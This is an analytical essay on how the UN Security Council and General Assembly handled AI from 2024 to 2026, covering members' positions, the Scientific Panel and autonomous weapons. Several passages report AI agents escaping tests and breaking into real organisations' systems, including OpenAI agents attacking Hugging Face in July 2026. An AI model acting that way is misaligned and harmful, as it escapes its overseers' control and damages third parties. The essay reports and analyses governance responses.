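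Anyone who wants to export American goods or technology to a listed company needs a licence, which the US will normally refuse. Alan Estevez, the official in charge, said the aim was to keep American technology from enabling human rights abuses, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 8 Entities to the Entity List* (2024). The bureau did not publish its evidence, and only US officials sit on the committee that decides. NtechLab is therefore a reasonable example of the US acting alone as judge, but a poor example of unfair competition.

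Nebenzia's argument about inequality was stronger. He said that Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend about $250 billion on AI infrastructure by 2025, and that most developing countries could not hope to keep up. He considered the widening gap one of the main threats connected with AI, including to peace. Russia offered technical assistance and joint projects, and announced an AI network for the BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Russia, China and India. Nebenzia also wanted algorithms to reflect each country's culture and traditions, to defend the "technological sovereignty" of states. LeCun had asked for much the same thing, but to protect people from a few companies.

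### Does AI belong in the Security Council?

Nebenzia said the Council was the wrong place to discuss AI. AI was a global issue, so it would be a mistake to "limit its discussion to the Council". World leaders had outlined the UN's arrangements for AI at the Summit of the Future, and these did not include the Council. He said military questions belonged with the Geneva experts' group on autonomous weapons, or perhaps with the UN Disarmament Commission. Since the experts had not yet agreed even on basic terminology, he thought it too early to discuss rules of responsible behaviour for weapons that use AI.

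Russia had made similar arguments that autumn when it voted against the Dutch and Korean text on military AI. Security Council Report explains that Russia saw a risk to the Geneva group's work and objected to criteria for the "responsible application" of AI. It also objected to the recognition of regional initiatives, which it thought should not dictate norms for everyone. Only North Korea joined Russia in voting against the text. A year later, both Russia and the US opposed the follow-up text, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

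The worry about duplication is weak here, because the text asked the Secretary-General to concentrate on subjects other than lethal autonomous weapons, which the Geneva group covers. Russia had another reason to prefer Geneva, where the experts work by consensus, so any one country can block agreement. Russia can also veto a Council resolution, but it cannot veto a briefing, and each Council president can choose the subject of one. The experts had been meeting since 2017, and that pace could suit a country that wanted no new rules.

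Blinken and Switzerland's Thomas Gürber had argued for a Council role on AI before Nebenzia spoke. Blinken said the Council had to deal with AI if it was to remain responsible for the greatest threats to peace. Gürber said the countries leading AI development were Council members and had "a special responsibility". He wanted the Council to anticipate the effects of new technology, act early, and contribute its view to discussions elsewhere. Slovenia's Mrs. Blokar Drobič, who spoke after Nebenzia, said the Council's responsibility for peace required it to address AI's risks. She called its role "complementary" to the Assembly's and wanted it to consider AI within its existing mandates.

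This answers part of Russia's objection. Nobody at the meeting had proposed to limit the discussion to the Council, and the Council has long dealt with terrorism and nuclear proliferation while other UN bodies worked on them too. But Nebenzia was right that governments had given the Council no role in the Pact or the Compact, and those who supported a role for it were vague about what it should do. Japan wanted it to consider scientific developments "systematically", Mozambique saw it leading efforts to make AI a force for peace, and Guyana asked it to consider how to advance the recommendations members had heard.

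The most concrete suggestions were about using AI in the UN's own work. France thought it could help monitor compliance with sanctions. The UK was writing a paper on AI in peacekeeping at the request of the UN's peacekeeping department, and Switzerland had helped build a tool for searching and analysing the records of ten Council meetings. Sierra Leone suggested that AI could look for signs of rising tension in data on troop movements and trade, help mediators gauge public feeling, and help decide where to send peacekeepers. Russia's objection hardly applies to these ideas, but they would not make AI outside the UN safer.

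### Rules for AI in war

Ecuador, Mozambique and Algeria wanted binding law. Ecuador's foreign minister, Gabriela Sommerfeld, asked for a legally binding framework on the design and use of lethal autonomous weapons. Mozambique wanted binding standards for AI in armed conflict generally, and Algeria wanted a binding framework against military uses that violate international law. Algeria's ambassador, Amar Bendjama, cited the UN's draft convention against cybercrime, which negotiators had approved that year under an Algerian chair, as proof that states could still agree. But that treaty is mainly about helping governments pursue criminals, and governments agree on that much more easily than on limits for their own armies.

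Sommerfeld also raised the possibility of an international body to regulate the "physical products" of AI, presumably chips and other hardware. She did not develop the idea, but it partly answers the Advisory Body's doubts about using the nuclear agency as a model, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can find copies of a program.

Other members preferred to start with existing law and voluntary principles. Switzerland said international law already applied in full to AI. The Republic of Korea promoted the "blueprint for action" from the military AI summit it had hosted in September, while the UK and Japan praised the American military guidelines. Malta hoped the Geneva group would reach consensus on "adequate regulation" of autonomous weapons, and Japan wanted that group to keep its central role. France said humans must always make the final decision to use force.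 Sierra Leone asked for clear international standards with human oversight, but did not say whether they should be binding.

Slovenia's Blokar Drobič said the risks were "not speculative or distant", citing reports that AI was being used in Gaza to identify targets in crowded residential areas, with many civilian casualties. She did not name Israel or the source of the reports. Guyana's Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett spoke more generally of drones that monitored and sometimes attacked civilians in the Middle East. In the United Nations press summary, she refers to the Occupied Palestinian Territory, but that phrase does not appear in the verbatim record. In October, Fu had blamed AI-driven algorithms for civilian casualties in Gaza and Lebanon, as CGTN reported, but did not mention either place in December. Blinken, whose government had vetoed the Gaza ceasefire draft a month earlier, did not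 mention Gaza in his statement.

The Republic of Korea's ambassador, Hwang Joon-kook, worried about irresponsible users of AI, especially North Korea, which was stealing cryptocurrency to pay for its weapons programmes. He also said that threats could come "from AI being out of human control", a danger most members did not mention. Nebenzia said that AI must not dominate human beings, and Fu wanted military systems to stay controllable, but only Hwang presented loss of control as a threat distinct from misuse. Less than two hours earlier, he had heard LeCun say that future superintelligent systems would remain under human control. Hwang did not explain how control might fail, and the only remedy he offered was "borderless cooperation".

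### Access for poorer countries, and the missing final report

The African members treated access to AI as a matter of security. Bendjama said the AI divide was about "sovereignty itself", and he wanted developing countries to be "equal architects" of international arrangements. Sierra Leone's Michael Imran Kanu thought African societies were more vulnerable to AI-generated disinformation because much of the continent is still building its digital infrastructure. He argued that besides receiving technology, countries need their own experts, laws and institutions. Mozambique said rapid innovation had left diplomats and other international decision makers far less time to write policy. It compared the electricity grid, which took 50 years to reach 100 million users, with ChatGPT, which took two months.

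Almost everyone supported closing this gap, but few mentioned money. The UK said it had given £58 million for AI research in six African countries. The Advisory Body's lowest estimate of the funding needed each year was several times that amount.

Of the fifteen members, only Guyana and Sierra Leone named the Advisory Body, and both backed its proposed global fund for AI. Guyana also welcomed the proposed network of training centres. The US, China and Russia did not name the body, whose work Guterres had called a "blueprint". Ecuador called the idea of a panel modelled on the UN's climate panel "an interesting one" without saying who had proposed it.

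Twelve members cited the Global Digital Compact. A country satisfied with the panel and the dialogue in the Compact had no need to return to the experts' advice, so leaving it out was little sign of disapproval. Guyana and Sierra Leone did return to it, because they still wanted the fund it proposed.

### No adopted text

Blinken closed the meeting at 11.50 a.m., a little over two hours after it began. No member had put forward a draft resolution, and the Council issued no presidential statement. Blinken had asked the members to "reject and to condemn" malicious uses of AI, but he proposed no text for them to adopt. A presidential statement would have needed Russia's consent. Russia had consented to the Swiss text on science in October, but that text did not mention AI.

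## What followed, 2025 to 2026

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025, eleven months after the Compact promised a Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue on AI, the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which set the terms for both. According to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Scientific Panel has 40 members from all regions, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They report each year to the Global Dialogue, which meets annually alongside other UN events and alternates between Geneva and New York.

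The Panel's size and yearly report are close to what the Advisory Body had recommended. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026. The United States voted against the appointments, although the Biden administration had accepted the Panel as part of the Compact.

Guterres spoke at a Global Dialogue event in New York on 25 September 2025. In *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, Klare (2025) described the UN as starting a major effort to assess AI and consider possible curbs on it. The two new bodies can assess AI but cannot impose curbs.

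The Panel has already fulfilled one of the Advisory Body's hopes by reporting on new dangers as they appeared. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Panel described in detail how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two months before the General Assembly opened that September and the Panel gave its account. The Panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, briefed the Security Council later in September, but he did so at France's invitation, and the Council has no regular arrangement for hearing from the Panel.

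### Money, training and autonomous weapons

The Advisory Body's proposals for poorer countries moved more slowly. The Compact had called for options for financing AI capacity, and Guterres presented a report on them in the summer of 2025. All the options were voluntary. A year after the Advisory Body's final report, the global fund was still only a set of suggestions.

The two leading AI powers also promoted their own programmes. China promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy, according to the transcript of the Council's September 2025 debate (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). The United States offered to export complete packages of AI technology so that allies and trading partners could build their own "sovereign" systems. Either offer could help a country more quickly than a UN fund or a network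 of training centres. But a country that builds its AI on American technology will still depend on American suppliers, and a common fund would have given it more choice.

Guterres's deadline for rules on autonomous weapons was already in doubt in September 2025, when he again asked for a binding treaty by 2026 to ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. Portugal supported him. France also wanted an international instrument, but told the same meeting that the Geneva experts' work "must continue beyond 2026". Russia repeated that the experts had not even agreed on terminology. China wanted to prevent weapons that operate "without human intervention", wording that might not cover a weapon whose operator merely approves its recommendations.

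A year later, a treaty still seemed distant. The Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, written after a Council meeting on 2 September 2026, mentions treaty language only as a possible eventual outcome. It predicts that the permanent members that are developing military AI will resist efforts to regulate it.

The General Assembly made more progress on military AI in general. Guterres recommended that states begin a "dedicated and inclusive process", and the Assembly has since set up recurring discussions. Discussions are easier to agree on than a ban because no army has to give anything up, but the United States and Russia both opposed the Assembly's 2025 text.

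### The Council discusses its own role

The Republic of Korea held the Council's presidency in September 2025 and made AI the subject of its signature event. It had prepared for this on 4 April by organising an "Arria-formula" meeting with Greece and France, an informal gathering that members can hold without the Council's formal approval. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) gives the April meeting's subject as the use of safe, inclusive and trustworthy AI for peace and security.

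President Lee Jae Myung chaired the formal meeting on 24 September, an open debate in which countries outside the Council could also speak. In two of its questions, Korea asked how the Council could help ensure that AI complied with international law and how it could use "its tools and mandates" against misuse. The United States had not asked about the Council itself in its December 2024 questions.

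Some of the answers were more specific than anything members had proposed nine months earlier. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, asked the Secretary-General to brief the Council regularly on AI developments that affect peace. Guyana said parties were already using AI to get around the Council's sanctions, and suggested using AI to catch them. It also wanted peacekeeping mandates to cover AI. Panama thought the Council should promote independent audits of AI systems. Poland, which was not a member, thought the Council could lead in writing rules for AI in war.

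Slovenia's request was the easiest to meet, because it required no new institution and the Secretary-General already briefs the Council on many subjects. The Polish and Panamanian ideas would have required the permanent members to accept limits on their own armies or companies.

Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, said his country's recent conflict with India was the first time one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous loitering munitions (drones that circle an area before striking) and high-speed cruise missiles against another. He was speaking for one side, but his general point that AI leaves less time for diplomacy before a crisis escalates doesn't depend on his account of the fighting. It also applies to countries that the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons does not cover.

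The briefers were Guterres, Bengio and Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford. Bengio told the Council almost the opposite of what LeCun had told it in 2024. He said scientists did not know how to build AI that would always follow instructions, and people might permanently lose control of it. He thought governments should plan for this even if it was unlikely. According to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, he expected that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years.

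Bengio also addressed verification, which Blinken had not covered when he spoke of enforcing norms. Countries that distrust each other will want proof that the others are keeping an agreement on AI. Bengio said researchers were working on ways to verify this through software and hardware, and compared the task to verifying nuclear agreements. Choi was more concerned with access, and wanted smaller models that learn from less data, along with public datasets and computing. This was close to what her Stanford colleague Li had requested.

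The Council adopted no text. On 31 December, the last day of its two-year term, Slovenia issued a joint statement on AI with France, Denmark and Greece. The four recalled the Council's "primary responsibility" for peace and committed themselves to "remain seized of the implications of AI to this mandate". They also said any use of AI must comply with international law. The Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, noted that they took no position on how to govern AI, and argued that this allowed interested members to follow the subject without a dispute over jurisdiction.

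The four members that made the statement could not commit the other eleven, and one of the four left the Council the next day. The UK and the Republic of Korea were not among them, although each had convened a formal meeting on AI. The statement had less support than the Swiss text on science of October 2024, which all fifteen members had accepted.

### What the Council lacks

On 2 September 2026 members held an "informal interactive dialogue" on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. The Council's president normally chairs such meetings, and France held the presidency that month. They are private, and the Council does not adopt decisions at them. The subject was relatively uncontroversial, since in 2024 and 2025 members had generally welcomed the use of AI in the UN's own work.

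The Center on International Cooperation, based at New York University, argues that the Council is aware of AI but badly equipped to deal with it. The Council has no structured access to technical expertise and doesn't consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries. It also struggles to establish who is responsible for an attack involving AI. This is a serious weakness because the Council was designed to deal with identifiable actors, and such an attack may involve a private company whose software outsiders cannot inspect.

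The Council must also determine under Article 39 of the UN Charter that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before it can impose sanctions or authorise force. Members have not worked out when AI would meet that threshold. An AI-assisted attack by one army on another looks fairly easy to classify, but classification is much harder when a company's AI agents escape from a test and break into foreign computers, since no government ordered the break-in and the company may not have intended it.

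The Center proposes regular briefings and better use of the Council's existing expert groups. It thinks a new subsidiary body would need more agreement among the permanent members than now exists. The proposal for regular briefings resembles Slovenia's request of a year earlier.

### France's briefing on frontier AI

France convened a ministerial briefing on 23 September 2026, chaired by Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot. By then, agents from several AI companies had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The Korean debate had already been the Council's third meeting on AI, though some press reports called the French briefing the second. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable AI. In December 2024, only one member had singled out loss of control.

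France also argued that this was the Council's business because AI makes expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. This is a good reason for the Council to address AI's role in weapons, since it has dealt with chemical and biological weapons for decades, but a weaker reason for it to deal with an AI system that acts against its developer's wishes.

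Bengio briefed the Council again, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. He said the companies admitted that their products posed catastrophic risks but offered "no convincing technical solutions", and he called for the most advanced AI models to be licensed. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition prevented them from slowing down.

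A single company probably could slow down, but it might lose its place to a rival. Bengio's remark is more convincing if several companies act together, or if governments require all of them to slow down, presumably through licensing.

Amodei told the Council that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could align, monitor and secure them. OpenAI does not appear to have met that standard, since its own agents had escaped from a test in July.

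The two executives' proposals were narrower than Bengio's. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei suggested starting with agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for dangerous models and ways to verify that states kept their commitments. Altman asked for shared standards for measuring what models can do and secure channels for governments and experts to warn each other about new vulnerabilities.

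Delangue, whose company was attacked in July, concluded instead that the greatest danger was an "asymmetry" of powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He said Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself because comparable American tools had more restrictions. He also warned that science-fiction imagery about AI was frightening the public and should not drive decisions.

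This is some of the best evidence for LeCun's case for open models, since restrictions meant to stop attackers also hindered a defender. But it is only one incident, and a model with few restrictions is just as available to attackers. Delangue also runs a business that hosts open models, so he gains if more people use them.

All four briefers wanted some form of shared reporting when AI systems cause or nearly cause harm. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, and Altman for a fast system to report and classify incidents. Amodei wanted countries to notify each other of incidents that matter for global security. Delangue went furthest and suggested requiring companies to share full "traces", the records of what an agent did at each step. Such records might show outsiders how an attack worked, but they could also contain private data or instructions that another attacker could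 copy. The Advisory Body had suggested in 2024 that states might report serious incidents through the Global Dialogue, so the UN already had a possible channel for these reports.

Barrot urged countries to make common rules within the UN. The British foreign secretary said people would get the full benefits of AI only once it was regulated. Neither Xinhua nor *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reported that the Council adopted any text.

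### How the American, Chinese and Russian positions changed

The American position changed most. Blinken had asked members to help set AI norms and eventually enforce them. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". He listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations he thought endangered progress. On military AI, Blinken had promoted guidelines tied to the law of armed conflict, whereas Kratsios promised that national security systems would meet American legal standards.

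Kratsios was rejecting more than the UN had created, since neither the Panel nor the Dialogue controls anything. He may have been worried about where they would lead. A year later he warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reported. This was slightly milder, because it did not reject the dialogue itself. But according to 尚 and 谭, he still said that rapid progress in frontier AI could not justify a pause. The administrations that Blinken and Kratsios served both wanted American companies to lead, and neither offered the Council a binding limit on them.

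China moved closer to accepting a role for the Council. In 2024 Fu had called the UN the main channel for governing AI without saying what the Council should do. In September 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, said the Council had an indispensable role in AI governance and in addressing "non-traditional security risks". He wanted it to consider how terrorists, extremists and criminal networks might misuse AI, and he supported using AI in peacekeeping. Neither proposal would restrict China. On military AI, he asked major countries to be prudent and responsible, which leaves each country to decide what that means.

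Ma also repeated Fu's complaint about technology barriers and proposed a global AI cooperation organisation. In September 2026 Fu again asked for equal attention to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) described the United States as rejecting international controls that day and China as calling for shared global governance. China's position is easier to hold in public, but China has not had to show which rules it would accept for its own developers.

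Russia's position changed least. In September 2025 its representative said that AI in general did not fit the Council's mandate, and that Western states were overrepresented among the fifteen members and might impose rules that suited them. He wanted cyberattacks discussed in the new UN forum on digital security, and weapons discussed in Geneva. He asked other members not to take this as hostility to the UN as a whole, and welcomed the Panel and the Dialogue. Unlike Kratsios, he took the largest risks seriously, at least in words, saying that an AI race without enough attention to safety could pose an existential risk to humanity.

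The complaint about Western seats has some basis, since the United States and five European countries held six of the fifteen seats in 2025. But Russia can veto any Council resolution it dislikes, a protection it lacks in the General Assembly.

Russia has a better case for worrying about debates that produce no text. The Center on International Cooperation argues that when states keep repeating an idea such as "meaningful human control", they help form customary international law, which comes from what states do and what they believe the law requires. If that is right, a meeting may affect the law even though no state can veto it. The effect is probably small so far, because speeches are weak evidence of what armies do, and the states with the most advanced military AI are among those resisting new rules.

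In September 2026 Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing AI's risks meant first of all ensuring human control over it. He wanted each state to decide on its own controls, and he said international dialogue had to be inclusive, consensual and intergovernmental. One country could then block an agreement, as in Geneva, and company executives would have no vote. National control also has a practical problem, because an agent that escapes onto the internet can reach computers in countries that had no say over its controls. The July attack had exposed this problem even though both companies were American.

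By then the United States and China had made a deal on AI incidents that the Center on International Cooperation calls "narrow". It fits Kratsios's preference for cooperation between sovereign governments, and it suggests that his objection to global governance did not extend to every agreement with a rival. The two countries have most of the leading developers, so even a limited deal could be useful. But it leaves out other countries that an incident might affect, and the briefers had requested a wider reporting system because of those countries.

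### Guterres's call for global rules

AI had become a common subject at the UN by September 2026. Speakers raised it in 128 of 194 statements in that month's annual General Assembly debate, whereas five delegations had raised it four years earlier. Guterres named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality.

He had asked the Council a year earlier for "coherent global regulatory frameworks", according to the United Nations transcript, and wanted AI systems to comply with international law from design to decommissioning. Such frameworks would go well beyond the Panel and the Dialogue. Kratsios had rejected centralised control at the same meeting, so any global rules would probably have to leave enforcement to national governments to win American support.
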